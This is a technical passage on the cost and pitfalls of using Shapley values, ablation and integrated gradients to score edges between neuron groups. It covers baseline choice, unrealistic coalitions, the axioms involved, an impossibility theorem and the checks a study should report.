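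### What grouping saves

Treating the 512 sources as 10 groups, with each group as one player, gives 1,024 coalitions, so exact Shapley values for the edges from every group to all 1,024 targets take 1,024 forward passes. The same passes give the remove-one effects and the interactions between groups. Sampling single neurons takes 50 times as many passes. Forward-mode integrated gradients can move a whole group at once, so it needs 500 passes. The three-player game that Saurez and colleagues use for attention heads also needs few passes because it has few players.

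The computation required is therefore a weak reason to avoid Shapley values for edges between adjacent layers with a few groups each. Grouping the targets doesn't change how much computation Shapley values need, but it reduces the computation for backward integrated gradients, which needs one backward pass per step for each target group.

The saving disappears quickly as the number of source groups grows. Fifteen groups have 32,768 coalitions, 20 have about a million and 30 have about a billion. Beyond 15 or 20 groups, sampling makes sense again, since it takes 2,000 passes for 100 orderings of 20 groups.

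Each input also needs its own passes, so exact scores for 10 groups on 1,000 images take about a million passes. If only the average scores matter, using a different random order for each image reduces this to about 11,000, because errors on different images tend to cancel. This doesn't work for a root mean square, because squaring makes random errors positive, which inflates weak edges. NeurFlow's graphs would need even more computation, because each target has its own sources and image patches, so targets could share few passes.

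Grouping helps least when the players are edges across the whole network. Four layers of 20 groups have 1,200 edges between them, too many to compute exact Shapley values. Each order includes 160,000 paths to a single output, so Shapley Flow would need 16 million path updates for 100 orders. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so even ordinary permutation sampling would take over 3 million passes for 100 orders on one pair of prompts. EAP-IG scores all of those edges with five backward passes and a few forward passes.

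## When do Shapley scores misdescribe a network?

More computation reduces the sampling error in Shapley scores, but even exact scores can misdescribe a network. Some problems come from the coalitions and the baseline, and these affect ablation or gradient scores too. Others come from summarizing many effects as one number per edge.

### Coalitions that never occur in use

With 20 source groups, half of the weight in a group's Shapley value falls on coalitions that lack at least ten of the other 19 groups. Such states seldom occur in a trained network's normal use, so its behaviour in them may reveal little about how it usually works.

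For example, suppose that two sources $a$ and $b$ always have the same activation on real inputs, 0 on half of them and 1 on the rest. A hidden neuron sits between them and the target:

$$t = a + 4\,\text{ReLU}(2a - 2b - 1)$$

On real inputs the hidden neuron never activates, so the target copies $a$. But setting $b$ to zero while $a$ stays at 1 activates the neuron and raises the target from 1 to 5. With baselines of zero, the payoff is 5 for $a$ alone, 0 for $b$ alone and 1 for both, so the Shapley values are 3 for $a$ and −2 for $b$. A graph would show $b$ strongly suppressing the target, even though $b$ never affects it on real inputs. Ablation has the same problem, since removing $b$ raises the target by 4. Integrated gradients gives the sensible scores of 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, because it moves both sources together.

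In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object that the Shapley scores of a model's inputs depend partly on how the model behaves on unrealistic data. They cite models that other researchers built to deceive KernelSHAP. These models discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates, so their scores made them look fair. Ordinary networks aren't trained to do this, but the example shows how much unrealistic coalitions can influence the scores.

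The usual reply is to choose a better replacement for absent sources. In the example, when both sources are at 1, the choice changes the scores a lot:

| Replacement for an absent source | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | −2 |
| Its mean, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Its value on a random other input | 1.5 | −1 |
| Its typical value given the sources present | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The mean works here only because 0.5 happens to keep the hidden neuron inactive. If its bias were −0.5 instead of −1, the problem would return. Values from another input are at least ones that each source really takes, but a coalition still mixes values from two inputs.

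Conditional replacement, in the last row, allows only realistic combinations, but $b$ gets half the credit because it carries the same information as $a$, even though the target doesn't use $b$ on real inputs. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and independent replacement a catch-22.

Conditional replacement is also hard to apply to activations, which rarely repeat exactly. If each source's activation is unique to one input, knowing any one source identifies the input, and the first source to join gets all the credit. Averaged over the orders, every source gets the same score, whatever the network does with it. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* demonstrates this with a linear model of diabetes that ignores seven of its ten features. The ignored features got nonzero scores, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Treating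 similar values as equal reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar values must be to count as equal.

A more promising replacement is a learned constant. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion removes information that the network needs, while spoofing inserts misleading information, as when $b = 0$ activates the hidden neuron. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component with the constant $a^*$ that keeps the output closest to the original on average:

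$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal output on input $X$, $M(X, a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. A constant contains no information about the particular input, so if fixing the component at its mean changes the output more than fixing it at $a^*$, the extra change must come from spoofing. In the example, fixing $b$ at any value of 0.5 or more leaves the target unchanged on every input, which correctly gives $b$ no effect.

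Li and Janson compared replacement values for ablation on the two-names task in GPT-2 Small. For the median component, ablation with the optimal constant did 11 per cent as much damage as ablation with zero, 33 per cent as much as with the mean, and 18 per cent as much as with values from other inputs. Most of the damage from the ordinary ablations therefore came from the replacement value, not from the loss of the component.

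Constants are difficult to use with Shapley values because the best constant for a group depends on which other groups are missing. A game with ten groups has 1,023 incomplete coalitions, and each could need its own constants. Li and Janson consider it intractable to find new constants for every candidate circuit, so they learn one constant per component while searching for the circuit. Training one constant per group on randomly chosen coalitions might be a workable compromise, but Li and Janson did not test it. Learned constants can also make the network appear to perform better than it does, because on a task where most answers are the same, a constant can supply the usual answer.

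### Zero or the mean

Even for a plain linear target, the baseline can decide whether an edge looks excitatory or inhibitory. Let $t = 2x$, with $x = 3$ on the current input and an average of 5 over all inputs:

$$\text{baseline } 0: \quad \phi_x = 2(3 - 0) = 6$$
$$\text{baseline } 5: \quad \phi_x = 2(3 - 5) = -4$$

Both scores are correct, because the source sends a signal of 6, which is 6 more than a silent source would send and 4 less than it usually sends. Integrated gradients and ablation give the same two scores, so switching methods does not help. The right baseline depends on whether the researcher wants to compare the source with a silent one or a typical one.

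Zero is a natural baseline after a ReLU, where it means the neuron is inactive, but it is arbitrary in layers whose activations have no natural zero. Adding 10 to $x$ on every input and subtracting 20 from the target's bias changes neither the target's activation nor the mean-baseline score, which stays at −4, but it raises the zero-baseline score from 6 to 26.

A mean baseline also has drawbacks. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the rest, its mean of 5 never occurs. And for a linear target, the signed scores average to zero over the whole dataset, however strong the edge is.

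Different meanings of absence are easy to confuse. With baselines of zero, the minimum of two sources at 5 and 1 should give each source a Shapley value of 1/2, as with the earlier minimum of two sources. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives 2.5 and −1.5 for the same baselines. Those values result from leaving an absent source out of the comparison, so that the minimum of the first source alone is 5.

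### Do the axioms fit the purpose?

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies its axioms, but someone must first choose the players, the payoff and how to treat absent parts. The axioms apply to the game those choices define, which may not match the network. In the diabetes example, the ignored inputs could not change the model's output, but they got credit because they changed the conditional averages.

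With a fixed baseline, the choice between Shapley values and integrated gradients also comes down to an axiom. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* derives both from a shared list plus one further condition each:

- Demand monotonicity, for the Shapley value: if the payoff never falls as a source rises, raising that source can't lower its score.
- Proportionality, for integrated gradients: if the payoff depends only on the sum of the sources and the baselines are zero, the scores are proportional to the activations.

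For inputs 5 and 1, a function that cubes their sum gives (5 + 1)³ = 216. Integrated gradients divides this into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Neither condition is obviously necessary for a good edge score.

Kumar and colleagues object mainly to additivity, which they say has no especially meaningful interpretation. But without additivity, the other axioms would allow a rule that divides the payoff equally among all sources that have any effect. In $\text{ReLU}(3a + b + c - 1)$, all three sources would get 4/3 despite their different weights. Additivity makes the scores follow the weights when the target is linear.

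If a target multiplies two independent sources with means of zero, and the baselines are those means, Shapley values give each source half the product, whatever the sources' sizes. For example, sources at 100 and 0.01 have a product of 1, so each gets 1/2. Kumar and colleagues consider this uninformative. The equal split is a reasonable way to share credit, since setting either source to its baseline makes the product zero, but it would be a poor guide to which source to adjust.

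*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a different criticism, based on logic. It treats a feature as relevant if its value belongs to some set of values that guarantees the prediction, but would no longer do so if any value were removed. The paper proves that, for any number of variables, there are Boolean functions in which irrelevant features get more credit than relevant ones.

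Shapley values can give a nonzero score to an irrelevant source. Suppose that a target is on if either of two sources is on, and that $a$ is on and $b$ is off. Because $a$ alone guarantees the result, $b$ is irrelevant. If absent sources are on or off at random with equal probability, the Shapley values are 3/8 for $a$ and −1/8 for $b$. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that such scores arise because the average includes coalitions that it should exclude. But the negative score makes sense, because knowing that $b$ is off makes the target less likely to be on when $a$ is unknown. If absent sources are instead set to zero, $b$ gets no credit because it is already at zero. A researcher who wants to know which sets of sources guarantee an activation should search for those sets directly.

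### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a common inference, that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output, can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function, value and baseline. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with independent replacement satisfy both requirements. The paper leaves conditional Shapley values for future work.

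The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary within an interval around its actual value, and at least some baseline values must lie outside that interval. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

One source is enough to show the main idea. Let its baseline be 0 and its actual value 2, and compare two possible targets:

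$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ are both 0 at the baseline and 2 at the actual value, so completeness requires the source to have a score of 2 in each. Yet near $x = 2$, raising the source raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The general proof changes the function outside the interval to give the feature any chosen score, without changing the function inside the interval.

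It follows that no test using only the scores can reliably tell two local behaviours apart. Let specificity be the worst-case probability that the test correctly recognizes the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip reaches this limit with 1/2 for each.

Worst cases might be rare in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and used the scores to predict the direction of the effect and whether it was large. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to chance on images. The image features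 were single pixels, which probably have little influence individually, so these results are weak evidence about groups of neurons.

#### Does it apply to edges inside a network?

The theorem also applies to internal edges when there are enough layers between the sources and the target. Those layers serve as the model, and the source activations serve as its features. A version of the theorem for several features at once covers groups of neurons.

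This problem doesn't arise when a source connects to a target neuron only through weights and a single ReLU, because the target can't rise with the source at some values and fall at others. Every marginal contribution is then either zero or has the sign of the weight times the source's distance from its baseline. If a source is above its baseline and has a positive score, raising it can't lower the target. But the score doesn't show whether a small change has any effect. For instance, one source of the silent neuron with three sources had a Shapley value of 1.33, although a small change in that source left the neuron silent.

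Grouping the targets removes even the guarantee about direction. Suppose that one source feeds two targets, and that the payoff is their sum:

$$t_1 = \text{ReLU}(4 - 4x), \qquad t_2 = \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the sum falls from 4 to 1, so the edge into the group scores −3. But increasing $x$ past 2 raises the sum.

The theorem concerns small changes around the actual activations, so it does not make the scores wrong as shares of the change from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend predicting the effects of small changes by running the model repeatedly with altered values. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a model's sensitivity to ten features with over 90 per cent probability, given a limit on how steeply the output can change. A researcher interested in one source group could start with 20 forward passes, each scaling the group's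 activation by a different factor between 0.9 and 1.1.

### What one number hides

A source with a constant effect can have the same Shapley value as one that is redundant or jointly necessary. The spread of a source's marginal contributions distinguishes the first case from the other two, because the spread is zero only when the effect is constant.

Plotting each source's average contribution against coalition size also separates redundant sources, whose contributions fall as coalitions grow, from jointly necessary ones, whose contributions rise. Permutation sampling already records these contributions, so the plot needs no extra passes. The plot doesn't show which other sources a source interacts with. Interaction indices do, but they produce a score for every pair, so it seems sensible to compute them only for the strongest edges.

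Neither the spread nor the plot shows when the scores of a group's members steadily cancel. This is a practical concern because Liu and colleagues measured cancellation between paths. Reporting the members' positive and negative scores separately would show the cancellation within a group.

### Groups chosen after seeing the scores

There are good reasons to score groups of features instead of individual ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary feature scores can't model some very simple functions of one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for group scores. But merging players changes the Shapley values, so the result depends on which groups the researcher chooses.

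Duplicate sources raise a similar problem, even when the researcher doesn't deliberately group them. Suppose that $a$ adds 0 alone and 6 once $b$ is present, and that another source $c$ carries the same information as $b$. Under conditional replacement, $a$ scores 4 if $b$ and $c$ are separate players, but 3 if the researcher leaves $c$ out. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree for this reason.

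Choosing the groups after seeing the scores is riskier. If 20 neurons have no real effect on a target, sampling error might still give ten of them an estimated score of +1 and the other ten −1. Grouping the neurons by sign and adding their scores then produces edges of +10 and −10, both of which would shrink towards zero in a fresh sample. The same problem arises when the effects are real but vary from input to input, because sorting by score exaggerates whatever was unusual about the inputs used.

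Grouping neurons by score can still help a researcher explore a network, but the researcher then needs to keep the groups fixed and recompute the edges on new inputs with new random orders. It is safer to group the neurons by something other than the scores, such as the images that activate them, before measuring any edges.

### Checks that a study should report

- **Baseline sensitivity.** Compute the scores with zero, the mean, and values from other inputs. Report how many of the strongest edges change sign or drop out of the top ranks. If conditional replacement or learned constants are used, describe how they were fitted.
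- **Sampling error.** Give the number of orders or coalitions and a standard error for each edge. Comparing the rankings from two independent halves of the sample is a simple further check. Variation between inputs needs its own error estimate, because exact scores on ten images can still be a poor guide to the next thousand.
- **Held-out interventions.** On inputs that played no part in the scoring, remove random sets of groups and compare the payoff with the sum of the remaining groups' scores plus the payoff of the empty coalition. In the three-source example, the scores of $b$ and $c$ predict a payoff of 1.33 for the pair, but the actual payoff is 1. The size of such errors shows how far an additive graph can be trusted. The test should use the same payoff and replacement values as the scores, and a separate test should remove single edges if readers might use the graph to decide what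 to delete.
- **Alternative groupings.** Repeat the analysis with a different number of groups and with another reasonable clustering method. Random groups of the same sizes provide a comparison for judging whether the chosen groups have unusually strong edges. Report each main edge's range across the reasonable groupings, and state whether the researchers chose the groups before or after seeing the scores.
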